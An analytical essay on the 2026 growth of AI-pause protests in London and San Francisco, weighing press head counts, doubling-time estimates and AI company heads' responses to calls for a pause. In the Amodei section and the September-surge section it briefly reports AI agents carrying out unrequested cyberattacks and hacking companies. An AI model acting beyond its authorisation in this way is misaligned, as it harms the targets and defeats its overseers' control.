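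The government could organise such an assembly, but making it binding would be harder. Ministers could promise to follow its decisions, but many of those would need new laws, which Parliament could refuse to pass. An assembly could reasonably decide how British schools and hospitals use AI, or whether a data centre gets built. It could not stop a company from training a model in California, so even if it voted unanimously for PauseAI's pause, it would have to ask the government to seek a treaty.

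If ministers refuse, Pull the Plug says it will set up a citizens' assembly itself. The discussion after the King's Cross march showed the main difficulty with that, because everyone there had chosen to join a protest. The discussion could help show what worried the marchers, but a minister could reasonably ignore its conclusions.

Pull the Plug could avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions and spare time by choosing the assembly's members by lot and paying them to attend. But a campaign group would still be choosing the question and the experts, and companies would say it had chosen them to get the answer it wanted. Pull the Plug would need to let somebody independent run the assembly, and accept the result even if the members were happy with the technology companies.

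### What company heads have said since

By early December 2026, neither Altman nor Amodei appears to have made the statement PauseAI asked for, though both had publicly supported slowing down.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He didn't mention protests as a reason.

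Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help, and that those governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting the training of models.

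He also thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 had "made little sense", because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act on their own, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause meant only for safety research, but it is less persuasive against PauseAI's 2023 demands, because governments could have used the time to negotiate a treaty and set up an agency, which takes years however weak the models are.

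Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call to slow down. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers, however, had no consensus on how to balance safety and innovation. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition was making the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. Pull the Plug's supporters would presumably agree with Karpf, since they object to a few companies making these decisions at all.

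Hassabis has also asked for an American standards body for frontier AI companies, modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Like his CERN proposal, the body would supervise development without stopping it.

In November, Amodei was blunter about a pause, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits would be great, and that the technology could be built safely.

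Only part of that answers PauseAI's question. The pause it asked about would apply only if every country stopped and auditors could check, so no authoritarian state could get ahead. Amodei's other two reasons would still apply. Someone who believes that AI can cure diseases and that careful companies can build it safely might not want to stop even if everyone else did. His answer to PauseAI is therefore probably no, though he hasn't said so directly. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Anthropic would be the judge of that, and only nine months before, it had dropped its commitment to pause.

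Amodei proposed a set of American laws. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, and the government could block risky training. The laws would also set a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

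Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause. But he thought Amodei hadn't really argued for his claim that careful companies could make the risks very small, and he considered Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

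Amodei's laws are closer to what PauseAI asked of governments in 2023 than to the statement it wanted from him at King's Cross. Both his laws and the 2023 proposal would let a public authority refuse to let a company train a model. But PauseAI wanted the refusal to apply in every country and last until the company could guarantee safety, whereas Amodei's speed limit would delay American companies for perhaps two or three months at a time.

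## What press accounts say about the movement's growth

Will Douglas Heaven's 2 March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review probably did more than any other report to present the King's Cross march as a sign of rapid growth. Several smaller sites quoted it or repeated its details, and at least one copied it.

Heaven spent a few hours watching a couple of hundred people march past the technology companies, chanting "Pull the plug" and "Stop the slop". One woman wore a homemade billboard that read "WHO WILL BE WHOSE TOOL?" The marchers' worries ranged from low-quality online content and abusive images to killer robots and human extinction.

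Heaven compared the march with two earlier London protests and called it a significant escalation. In May 2023, two or three people stood outside a lecture hall and heckled the hundreds who had come to hear Sam Altman. In June 2025, a few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Heaven that the group seemed to be on "a somewhat exponential path, matching the progress of AI itself".

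The article's headline circulates in two versions. A reposted copy is titled *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), but Clawde's newsletter post *I read about an anti-AI protest. Here's what I think*, written in the voice of an AI, gives the last word as "yet". The magazine may have changed the word after publication. Either way, "one of the biggest" is more cautious than the organisers' claim to the record, which Heaven reported only as their claim. But "yet" also suggests that bigger protests will follow, which nobody could have known on 2 March.

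### Three protests out of many

Heaven's comparison is good evidence that far more people came in February 2026 than in June 2025. Business Insider counted about 60 people at the June protest at Google DeepMind, and even a couple of hundred is more than three times that. Careless counting is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Heaven's figures are much weaker evidence of how fast the movement was growing, because the three events had little in common. The people outside Altman's talk may never have tried to gather a crowd. PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind on a Monday, without a partner, and probably had help from volunteers who were in London for its conference. The march took place on a Saturday, and perhaps half the marchers came with Pull the Plug or a smaller group. Some of the increase in turnout therefore came from marching on a weekend and involving a second organisation,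 but the figures can't show how much.

The growth also depends on the starting point. The march was roughly 70 to 100 times as large as a group of two or three hecklers, but only ten times as large as either of two London protests that Heaven left out. Those protests, in May 2024 and February 2025, drew about 20 people each.

Press accounts suggest that the campaigners became better organised between May 2024 and February 2026. At the May 2024 protest, a WIRED reporter quoted by Slashdot watched them practise a chant outside the science ministry. They shouted that they wanted safe AI, but hesitated when asked when they wanted it, until somebody offered "Later?" They then huddled and came up with a better chant. By February 2026 they had a host with a microphone who warmed up the crowd at every stop.

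The San Francisco protests in 2026 were smaller in September than in July, but this probably had more to do with the time of day than with any loss of interest in AI. In July, Sloan marched with a crowd in the low hundreds. On 17 September, Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. That was a Thursday morning, and PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street the same week.

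Local newspapers in London had also described the protests as growing before Heaven did. Three days before the June 2025 protest, a caption in Foot's article said that protests had been growing since the two-man demonstration of 2023. That was true measured from 2023, but the most recent London protest with a known head count had been no larger than the one nine months before it. A week later, the Islington Tribune wrote that "hundreds more" had joined the two men's calls. It was presumably counting supporters rather than protesters, because no PauseAI protest in London had drawn anywhere near that many people.

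### A free Saturday

Heaven found the marchers cheerful. One man told him he had come because he had a free Saturday. Almost no one seemed to expect the companies to listen, and Fournes didn't seem to either.

The organisers had advertised the march partly as a good day out. Pull the Plug's sign-up form promised free food and hot drinks, asked people to bring a friend, and called the event the first AI march in the UK, something to tell their children about one day. (If it really was the first, it was automatically the largest *march*, and only the comparison with protests that stayed in one place meant anything.)

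Friends seem to matter a great deal to turnout. The post *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* says virtually everyone there personally knew someone else who was going. It compares recruiting protesters to getting people to see your band at the local bar, where posters bring in few strangers. Most of those who came had not turned up for earlier protests, such as PauseAI's, and the writer wasn't sure why they came to this one.

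If London is similar, a head count partly measures how many friends the organisers and their supporters have. Turnout can then rise quickly when a new group joins, because its members bring their own friends, and level off once everyone has asked the people they know. Someone who comes because he is free that Saturday may be busy the next time. But a protest that attracts people with only a mild interest in its subject has many more potential recruits than one that attracts only the committed.

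### Transformer and The Spectator

Transformer also found the march far larger than the June 2025 protest, but called the numbers "tiny" next to London's biggest protests for other causes. That seems fair, since even by the police estimate, the march against the far right four weeks later was more than 150 times as large.

Transformer still thought the march might have laid the foundations of a mass movement, mainly because of the mix of people who came. It had also seen research by Social Change Lab that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Transformer suggested that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon could so bring in more people, though the marchers it asked hadn't been following the dispute.

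Transformer cautiously predicted what the coalition might become, and said the next test would be to hold it together and expand it. By the end of the year PauseAI and Pull the Plug were marching separately, so the coalition had not held together in the form Transformer saw.

Miller told Transformer that the march would be "tiny compared to what comes next". He also made the claim of exponential growth in Heaven's article, so the boldest statements about growth in both publications came from the same organiser. Both articles attributed the statements to him, but readers who saw both may have thought that two reporters had separately found evidence of exponential growth.

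Evans, in The Spectator, thought the marchers were miserable. He described a reluctant response when the host asked who liked free food, and "tired, hungry" activists eating rice in the church hall. His account differs sharply from Heaven's. Cold weather and a long afternoon may have lowered the marchers' mood by the end, but Evans was also writing a comic column and had reason to emphasise their gloom.

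Evans likened current fears about AI to those of the 1970s, when, he wrote, experts predicted that the silicon chip would leave virtually everyone in Britain without work by 1999. If the comparison holds, the protests should shrink as people find that they still have jobs. But one failed forecast about computers is weak evidence about a technology that is improving as quickly as AI. His argument also leaves out the fear of extinction, even though he heard the crowd chant about it enthusiastically. He didn't compare the march with any earlier protest, so his column is no evidence either way about whether the movement had grown.

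### How much attention the press paid

Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* doesn't describe what The Independent and The Wall Street Journal reported about the march, and their coverage could have been anything from a full article to a captioned photograph. Appearing in those papers probably helped PauseAI look established, but it isn't evidence that more people were protesting.

Press interest is a poor measure of a protest's size. The London protest in May 2024 was small, but both Gordon and WIRED's reporter went to see it. Timing can affect coverage more than size does. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the conflict over Anthropic and the war in Iran had reduced the coverage.

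The participant who half regretted adding to the headcount said that press coverage of the march as a protest about extinction might make up for the speeches. This participant found coverage by the local news site SWLondoner surprisingly positive and MIT Technology Review's coverage mixed.

### How 500 people came to march

Within days, small websites were reporting that 500 people had marched, without naming a source. That figure was Pull the Plug's estimate for the whole day.

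Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026), dated 3 March, used "500 March" in its headline and "up to 500" in its opening sentence. Two days later, Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) repeated Heaven's comparison, keeping his two or three hecklers and his few dozen protesters at Google DeepMind but replacing his couple of hundred marchers with 500. It quoted Miller's remark to MIT Technology Review right afterward, so a reader could easily think Heaven had counted 500 people.

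On 9 March, Bowling (2026) wrote in *Anti-AI Protests Hit London* that around 500 people had started at OpenAI's office at noon. This is the least plausible account, since every other figure for that spot is under 300. Bowling's figure is a generous total for the whole day, presented as the number of people there at the start.

None of these sites credits Pull the Plug, so the link to its estimate is an inference, but other details they copied suggest it. Intelligibberish quotes Harry Atkinson, "a filmmaker at the march", who complained that a sandwich is more regulated than AI. Atkinson is one of Pull the Plug's two founders. In *The Picket Line*, an essay by thesythesis.ai, an unnamed "attendee" tells a reporter the same thing about a supermarket sandwich. Both sites and Bowling list the same five organising groups.

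They probably took these details from a single news report whose writer had talked to Pull the Plug, and the figure of 500 may well have come from it too. If so, their agreement is no better evidence than one organiser's estimate. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* gives "a few hundred" instead.

The table below shows how much the apparent growth depends on the figures used. It treats "a couple of hundred" as 200 and uses Business Insider's count of 60 for the "few dozen" people at Google DeepMind.

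| Account | Earlier protest | King's Cross march | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A few dozen, June 2025 | About 300 | 5 times |
| Heaven | 2 or 3, May 2023 | A couple of hundred | 67 to 100 times |
| Intelligibberish | 5, May 2023 | 500 | 100 times |
| Future Humanism | 2 or 3, May 2023 | 500 | 167 to 250 times |

Transformer's figure is the smallest partly because it covers only eight months, while the others cover almost three years. It is also the most useful of the four, because it compares two planned protests in the same part of London and uses a peak figure for the march. Future Humanism's figure is the largest because it uses the smallest starting point and the largest total available.

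### One number, opposite conclusions

Writers who disagreed about the movement's prospects cited the same figure of 500 people. Future Humanism asked whether 500 people today might mean 5,000 tomorrow and reported that PauseAI called its growth exponential, although the article had earlier quoted Miller's "somewhat". Bowling, who was selling AI tools to small businesses in Appalachia, thought 500 was significant for a new movement but modest compared with the big climate protests, and told his readers not to worry about being on the wrong side.

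thesythesis.ai saw the number as proof of weakness. The essay compares the march with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and whom the government sent 14,000 troops to suppress. Luddites worked side by side and could point to the loom that had replaced them. AI takes one copywriter's job here and one analyst's there, the essay argues, so the people who lose out never meet and have no factory gate to gather at. Hollywood's writers and actors won limits on AI in 2023 because they already had strong unions.

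Both thesythesis.ai and Future Humanism cite a September 2025 survey of 1,928 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society. In the survey, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when regulating AI. Future Humanism took the result to mean that the marchers spoke for millions, while thesythesis.ai took it to mean that almost everyone who was worried had stayed at home.

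Neither conclusion follows from the survey. People can want tougher regulation without wanting a pause or a binding citizens' assembly, and most people never march for most of what they believe. The argument about scattered workers is better and may well explain why AI has caused so few strikes outside industries with strong unions. But it applies only to people who protest because they have lost work. Many of the King's Cross marchers came because they feared extinction or opposed data centres, and they didn't need to share a workplace to find one another.

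## How fast attendance has grown

Joseph Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the chapter's protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially since the chapter began, doubling about every seven months.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in attendance over several years. If 300 people marched in February 2026 and attendance doubled every seven months, about 1,000 would march a year later and a million around the end of 2032. If it doubled every 14 months, attendance wouldn't reach a million until late 2039.

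### Doubling times in London

Working out a doubling time takes only two head counts and the time between them:

*Doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln (later count ÷ earlier count)*

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For example, attendance rose fivefold, from about 60 at the Google DeepMind protest on 30 June 2025 to about 300 at the King's Cross march 8.0 months later. Since ln 5 is about 1.609, the doubling time is 8.0 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or 3.4 months.

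The table covers only London protests, because comparing a small protest in one city with a later, larger one in another could suggest growth even if attendance had not grown in either city.

| Period | Attendance | Months between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 2 to 20 | 11.8 | 3.6 months |
| May 2024 to June 2025 | 20 to 60 | 13.6 | 8.6 months |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 60 to 300 | 8.0 | 3.4 months |
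| February to November 2026 | 300 to about 1,000 | 8.7 | 5.0 months |

None of these is very close to seven months. Over the three and a half years, attendance rose from two people to about 1,000. That is nearly nine doublings, or one every 4.7 months, so on these counts attendance grew faster than Miller claimed.

The first count distorts the average, though. If four people had attended the first protest instead of just Miller and Stewart, the doubling time for the first year would have been 5.1 months instead of 3.6. Adding two people to the King's Cross count would not visibly change the average.

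A later starting point gives slower growth and may explain Miller's figure of seven months. The reader who questioned his figures thought turnout had been about the same in November 2023 and May 2024. If 20 people protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, attendance doubled every 7.1 months on average to reach 300 at King's Cross. But Miller's recollections suggest that at least one British protest that autumn drew 30 or 40 people. Starting from 35 in late October, the doubling time is about nine months.

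The table also leaves out the protest in Parliament Square in February 2025, which drew about 20 people. With that protest included, attendance didn't grow for nine months, then tripled in less than five. Miller said the February protest was "a genuine anomaly" because he had been busy and had put far less work into it. He added that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising.

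That is a fair reason to ignore one low count, but it casts some doubt on Miller's broader view that AI progress will be the main cause of the chapter's growth. Around mid-2025 he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK, and Matilda da Rui later joined him as deputy director. Their extra work probably produced some of the growth since then. The chapter costs about £100,000 a year, so it can't keep doubling its organisers' hours every seven months.

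Miller called the reader's criticisms "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant anyone to take seven months seriously as a specific number. His main point was that the protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating. It was accelerating in absolute terms, with attendance rising by 18, 40 and 240 people over the first three steps in the table and by about 700 over the last, which came after he wrote. But any steady exponential growth adds more people each time. If the percentage growth had been accelerating too, the doubling times would have shortened at each step, but they rose, fell and rose again.

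### How much of King's Cross to count

Two of the four doubling times depend on the figure of 300 people for the King's Cross march, many of whom came with Pull the Plug or a smaller group. The June 2025 count is also uncertain, since Business Insider counted about 60 people and the reader counted about 75.

The next table repeats the calculation for June 2025 to February 2026, using different answers to both questions. PauseAI probably brought 120 to 180 of the marchers, though one marcher's guess implied only about 75.

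| People counted in February 2026 | Doubling time from 60 | Doubling time from 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone) | 3.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 180 | 5.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 150 | 6.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 120 | 8.0 months | 11.8 months |
| 75 | 25 months | No growth |

Estimates of how fast PauseAI's protests were growing range from doubling every three and a half months to hardly growing at all, depending on who is counted. The likelier estimates, in the middle three rows, are doubling times of 5 to 12 months. Seven months is within that range, but other doubling times in it would lead to very different crowd sizes by 2030.

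The reader preferred to count only people asking for a pause, and gave a rough series of 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is a doubling about every ten months. The 40 is hard to reconcile with the reader's own count of about 75 for June 2025, and the reader admitted writing the comment quickly.

Registrations give Miller better support, because PauseAI's list left out people who signed up only with Pull the Plug. According to the reader, more than 100 people registered for the June 2025 protest and 227 for King's Cross. The doubling time would be 6.7 months if 100 people had registered in June, and 7.6 months if 110 had. Miller replied that the sign-ups showed a similar trend. But two protests are too few to establish a trend, and the announcement of a coalition march may have attracted people to PauseAI's page who would not have registered for an ordinary protest.

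### San Francisco, Paris and Downing Street

Protests after February 2026 offer a way to check the claim against events that Miller couldn't have used to make it.

San Francisco had two large marches, on 21 March and in July. Estimates centre on about 200 people for each, but individual counts range from dozens to 350. If attendance doubled every seven months, it would have grown from 200 in March to nearly 300 in July. The estimates vary too much to distinguish growth of that size from no growth.

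Over a longer period, San Francisco's protests seem to have grown more slowly than London's. If 35 people protested there in October 2023 and 200 in March 2026, attendance doubled about every eleven and a half months. Different groups organised the two protests, so this rate reflects what campaigners in the city could achieve rather than one organisation's progress.

In the autumn the protests also spread. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported on a nationwide American protest in October that called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for Congress to regulate, and that included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. PauseAI's French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November. According to Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026), the march would go from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand an international treaty. This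 route suited the demand better than a walk past company offices, because it linked the embassies of the two governments that would have to sign the treaty first.

A doubling time for attendance in London doesn't capture growth from protests spreading to other cities. If campaigners hold protests in ten cities instead of one, the movement can grow a lot without any single crowd getting bigger. The number of cities can also overstate growth, because a small group can announce protests in many cities and get five people at each.

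The Downing Street protest in mid-September was the first in London that might have shown whether attendance was still growing. If attendance had kept doubling every seven months, about 570 people would have come. Foot described a surge in support for PauseAI but gave no head count for the protest, so this prediction can't be checked. Even an accurate count would have been hard to compare with King's Cross, because the Downing Street protest was on a weekday, when most people with jobs would have been at work.

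### Two marches from the BBC to Downing Street

PauseAI UK's march on 21 November is a much better test because it was on a Saturday, like the King's Cross march. Starting from 300 people in February, doubling every seven months gives about 710 by that date.

*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. Mills gave the same figure and reported that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date. But *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, mentioned only "hundreds" of marchers.

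Anadolu, the most established of the three outlets, published several photographs of the day. It also used "hundreds" for the King's Cross march, so its reporter may use the word for any crowd between 200 and 1,000. The two reports of 1,000 may share a source, possibly PauseAI. CiudadCCS quoted a marcher who had spoken to "international media", which suggests it relied at least partly on other outlets.

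Neither report specified whether 1,000 was the peak attendance or the total for the day. In February, Pull the Plug's total for the day was 500, while the usual figure for the peak was 300. If the November figure was also a total and the same ratio applied, the peak was about 600. The doubling time would then be 8.7 months, longer than Miller claimed, and the protest would just meet the target he set in his review of being at least twice as large as February's.

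| Peak attendance on 21 November | Doubling time from 300 in February |
|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9 months |
| 600 | 8.7 months |
| 710 | 7.0 months |
| 900 | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 5.0 months |

All but the last of these are compatible with "hundreds", so the November march neither confirms nor refutes a seven-month doubling time starting from 300.

But the starting point should probably be PauseAI UK's share of the 300 people in February, because that crowd came for several groups, while PauseAI UK organised the November march. If PauseAI brought 150 people in February and 1,000 in November, its turnout doubled every 3.2 months. If it brought 180 in February, the highest plausible figure, doubling every seven months would have brought only about 430 in November. Unless the November march was smaller than that, PauseAI's turnout grew faster than Miller had claimed.

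Leaving out King's Cross gives a similar result. PauseAI held its own protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, nearly 17 months before the November march. If attendance grew from 60 to 1,000 over that period, it doubled every 4.1 months. With the reader's figure of 75 for June and the lower figure of 600 for November, it doubled every 5.6 months. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the June protest was on a Monday and the November march was on a Saturday, and some of Pull the Plug's supporters may have joined in November too.

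Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched from the same place to the same destination, also on a Saturday. Pull the Plug had asked people to come from about noon to four o'clock, as it had in February. Mills reported hundreds of marchers, some with placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us", and Kumar called it a huge protest. The Metropolitan Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

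The two marches are unusually easy to compare because the day of the week, the route and the season were nearly the same. If PauseAI drew 1,000 people, it drew more than Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion combined, even though Miller had described PauseAI and Pull the Plug as equals in February. If it drew 600, the crowds may have been about the same size. Adding the two attendance figures would overstate the movement's size, because some people probably went to both marches.

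The growth rate of Pull the Plug's turnout can't be calculated. The group probably brought between 120 and 180 people to King's Cross, about as many as PauseAI, so "hundreds" in December could mean modest growth or a several-fold increase. Extinction Rebellion, which has far more experience of organising large street protests, may also have supplied much of the crowd.

### PauseAI's bell curve

PauseAI UK's theory is that attendance should keep growing as AI improves, because more people will see enough evidence to worry about superhuman AI. It assumes that the amount of evidence people need follows a bell curve. A few people, such as Meindertsma, became worried after reading a book, and a few might not worry until something terrible happened to them, but most are somewhere in between.

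Miller argues that if AI keeps improving exponentially, the number of worried people will grow "commensurately". He expects most recruits to join because of the AI companies' own progress. PauseAI UK therefore leaves persuading the general public mostly to other organisations, and concentrates on having local groups, training and a protest ready for people who are already worried.

If people's thresholds follow a bell curve, however, the doubling time lengthens as more people become worried. Suppose the evidence grows in equal steps of one standard deviation, the usual measure of the curve's width. When it is enough to persuade only people whose thresholds are at least three standard deviations below average, about 0.1% of the population is worried. One step later the share is 2.3%, about 17 times as large. The next three steps bring it to 16% (about seven times as large), 50% (about three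 times) and 84% (less than double).

Growth on this model is therefore explosive at first and slows as worry becomes common. If evidence arrived faster and faster, it could offset the slowdown for a while. But AI can improve exponentially without exponential growth in what ordinary people see as evidence of danger. An AI system twice as good at mathematics may seem no different to someone who uses it to write emails.

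The model also describes worry rather than attendance, and most worried people never march. Miller acknowledges this gap and sees it as the chapter's job to close it. Attendance could keep doubling long after worry levels off if the chapter persuades a larger share of worried people to come. It could also stall while worry is spreading quickly, as it did in early 2025, when Miller was too busy to organise properly. Head counts alone can't show whether the level of worry or the share of worried people who march is changing.

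### The September surge

In September 2026 Miller told Foot that PauseAI had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, on an exponential curve that resembled AI's, but that "it has all completely changed" in the previous week.

He thought the main reason was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. News of AI agents hacking companies had appeared at about the same time. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, and Miller said huge numbers were joining for the first time. Huck reported that Laiba Rehman, the volunteer who had put her studies on hold, helped organise an emergency protest in response to Coxon's warning.

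A shock explains the surge much better than steady growth, because dramatic news can reach millions of people at once. Steady growth is too slow. A group that doubles every seven months grows by only about 2.3% in a week. At that rate, PauseAI would already have needed nearly 900,000 supporters to gain even 20,000 in a week, and it plainly had far fewer.

The bell curve allows for a shock, because a single alarming event can push many people over their thresholds on the same day, especially if many were already close. But Coxon's resignation gave the public a reason to believe what some researchers already thought, without making AI more capable. That kind of evidence depends on who speaks out and whether newspapers report it. The hacking stories fit Miller's theory better because they involved AI systems doing something new and frightening.

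Given the surge, the five-month doubling time between February and November may not reflect steady growth. The two head counts would be the same whether attendance rose smoothly through the spring and summer or stayed near its February level until September and then tripled. San Francisco's marches were about the same size in March and July, which is slight evidence for the second pattern, but they took place in another country and the estimates are poor.

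If shocks cause most of the growth, the average doubling time is a poor predictor of turnout at the next protest. Attendance could stay flat in a quiet year, or grow more after a single disaster than in several years of doubling. People who join because of a frightening headline may also lose interest once the story is out of the news. The November march is encouraging for PauseAI on this point, since at least hundreds of people came more than two months after the surge began.

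Miller's plan for a mass movement depends on a serious AI catastrophe that alarms millions of Britons but stops short of threatening human survival. In his scenario, protests double in size every seven months until the catastrophe, and then a million people march in Westminster. The reader pointed out that doubling alone would produce only about 10,000 marchers by February 2029, by which time some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human experts. The catastrophe would have to make that crowd 100 times larger to reach a million.

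The reader put the chance of the whole scenario, including a government response, at about 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a large enough warning, and a 10% chance that the government then acts. Miller objected that the last two were closely linked, because a government would be fairly likely to act after a real catastrophe, and he put the chance of the warning at 30%. He is right that the calculation is misleading if the 10% for government action ignores the warning. But neither had much evidence for these percentages. The September surge showed that a warning could bring in tens of thousands of sign-ups, which is still far short of a million people in the street.

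### Sign-ups, polls and people in the street

"Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, so even if all of the roughly 1,000 people on the November march had joined in September, they would be at most about 5% of the new supporters. Many of the new supporters may have lived far from London. Foot didn't specify what signing up involved, and it may have required only an email address.

Registering for a particular protest predicts attendance much better than being on PauseAI's mailing list. The reader estimated that about three quarters of those who registered in June 2025 came, so PauseAI can predict its turnout reasonably well from its event pages.

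There were even fewer active volunteers. Before the surge, Miller said that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably join an event when asked. If most of those 100 came to King's Cross, they could have been more than half of the people PauseAI brought. They could have been at most about a tenth of a crowd of 1,000 in November, so most of that crowd would have been newcomers or occasional participants.

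Miller's other scenario needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests, as dedicated. Growing from 100 to 10,000 takes nearly seven doublings, or a little under four years if each takes seven months. He gave himself a 20% chance of getting there before AI transforms the world, or about 50% with ten staff.

Attendance at the group's training conferences has grown more slowly. About 60 volunteers came to the first one in London in June 2025, and PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees at the next. That number may understate interest, because PauseAI closed applications and opened a waiting list. Marches have no such limit, which is one reason to prefer them as a measure of growth.

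Opinion polls suggest that far more people support limits on AI than attend these protests. In October 2023, Campaign for AI Safety publicised a poll by YouGov and Control AI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In the poll, 60% of people in the UK backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human abilities. Control AI had an interest in the result and may have influenced the wording of the questions. Even so, 60% of British adults is more than 30 million people, and PauseAI had not yet drawn 50 to a protest in the country.

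That poll creates a problem for the bell curve. If most of the population had already passed the threshold of concern in 2023, growing concern can't explain why protests became many times larger over the next three years, because support of 60% can't even double. Perhaps many people who told YouGov they wanted a ban had hardly thought about it and became worried only later. In that case the curve would have to show how strongly people feel, which a yes-or-no question doesn't measure.

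Later surveys found similar majorities on related questions. Real Media cited one in which around nine in ten people in the UK wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and benefit to society ahead of economic gains and speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. These surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they can't show a trend, and thinking that AI is developing too fast is a much milder opinion than wanting a worldwide ban.

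If British support for a ban was still about 60% in November 2026, roughly one in every 30,000 supporters marched with PauseAI that month. In October 2023, fewer than one in 600,000 did. PauseAI could therefore double its crowds many more times without changing anyone's mind about AI, if it could persuade more of the people who already agreed with it to march.
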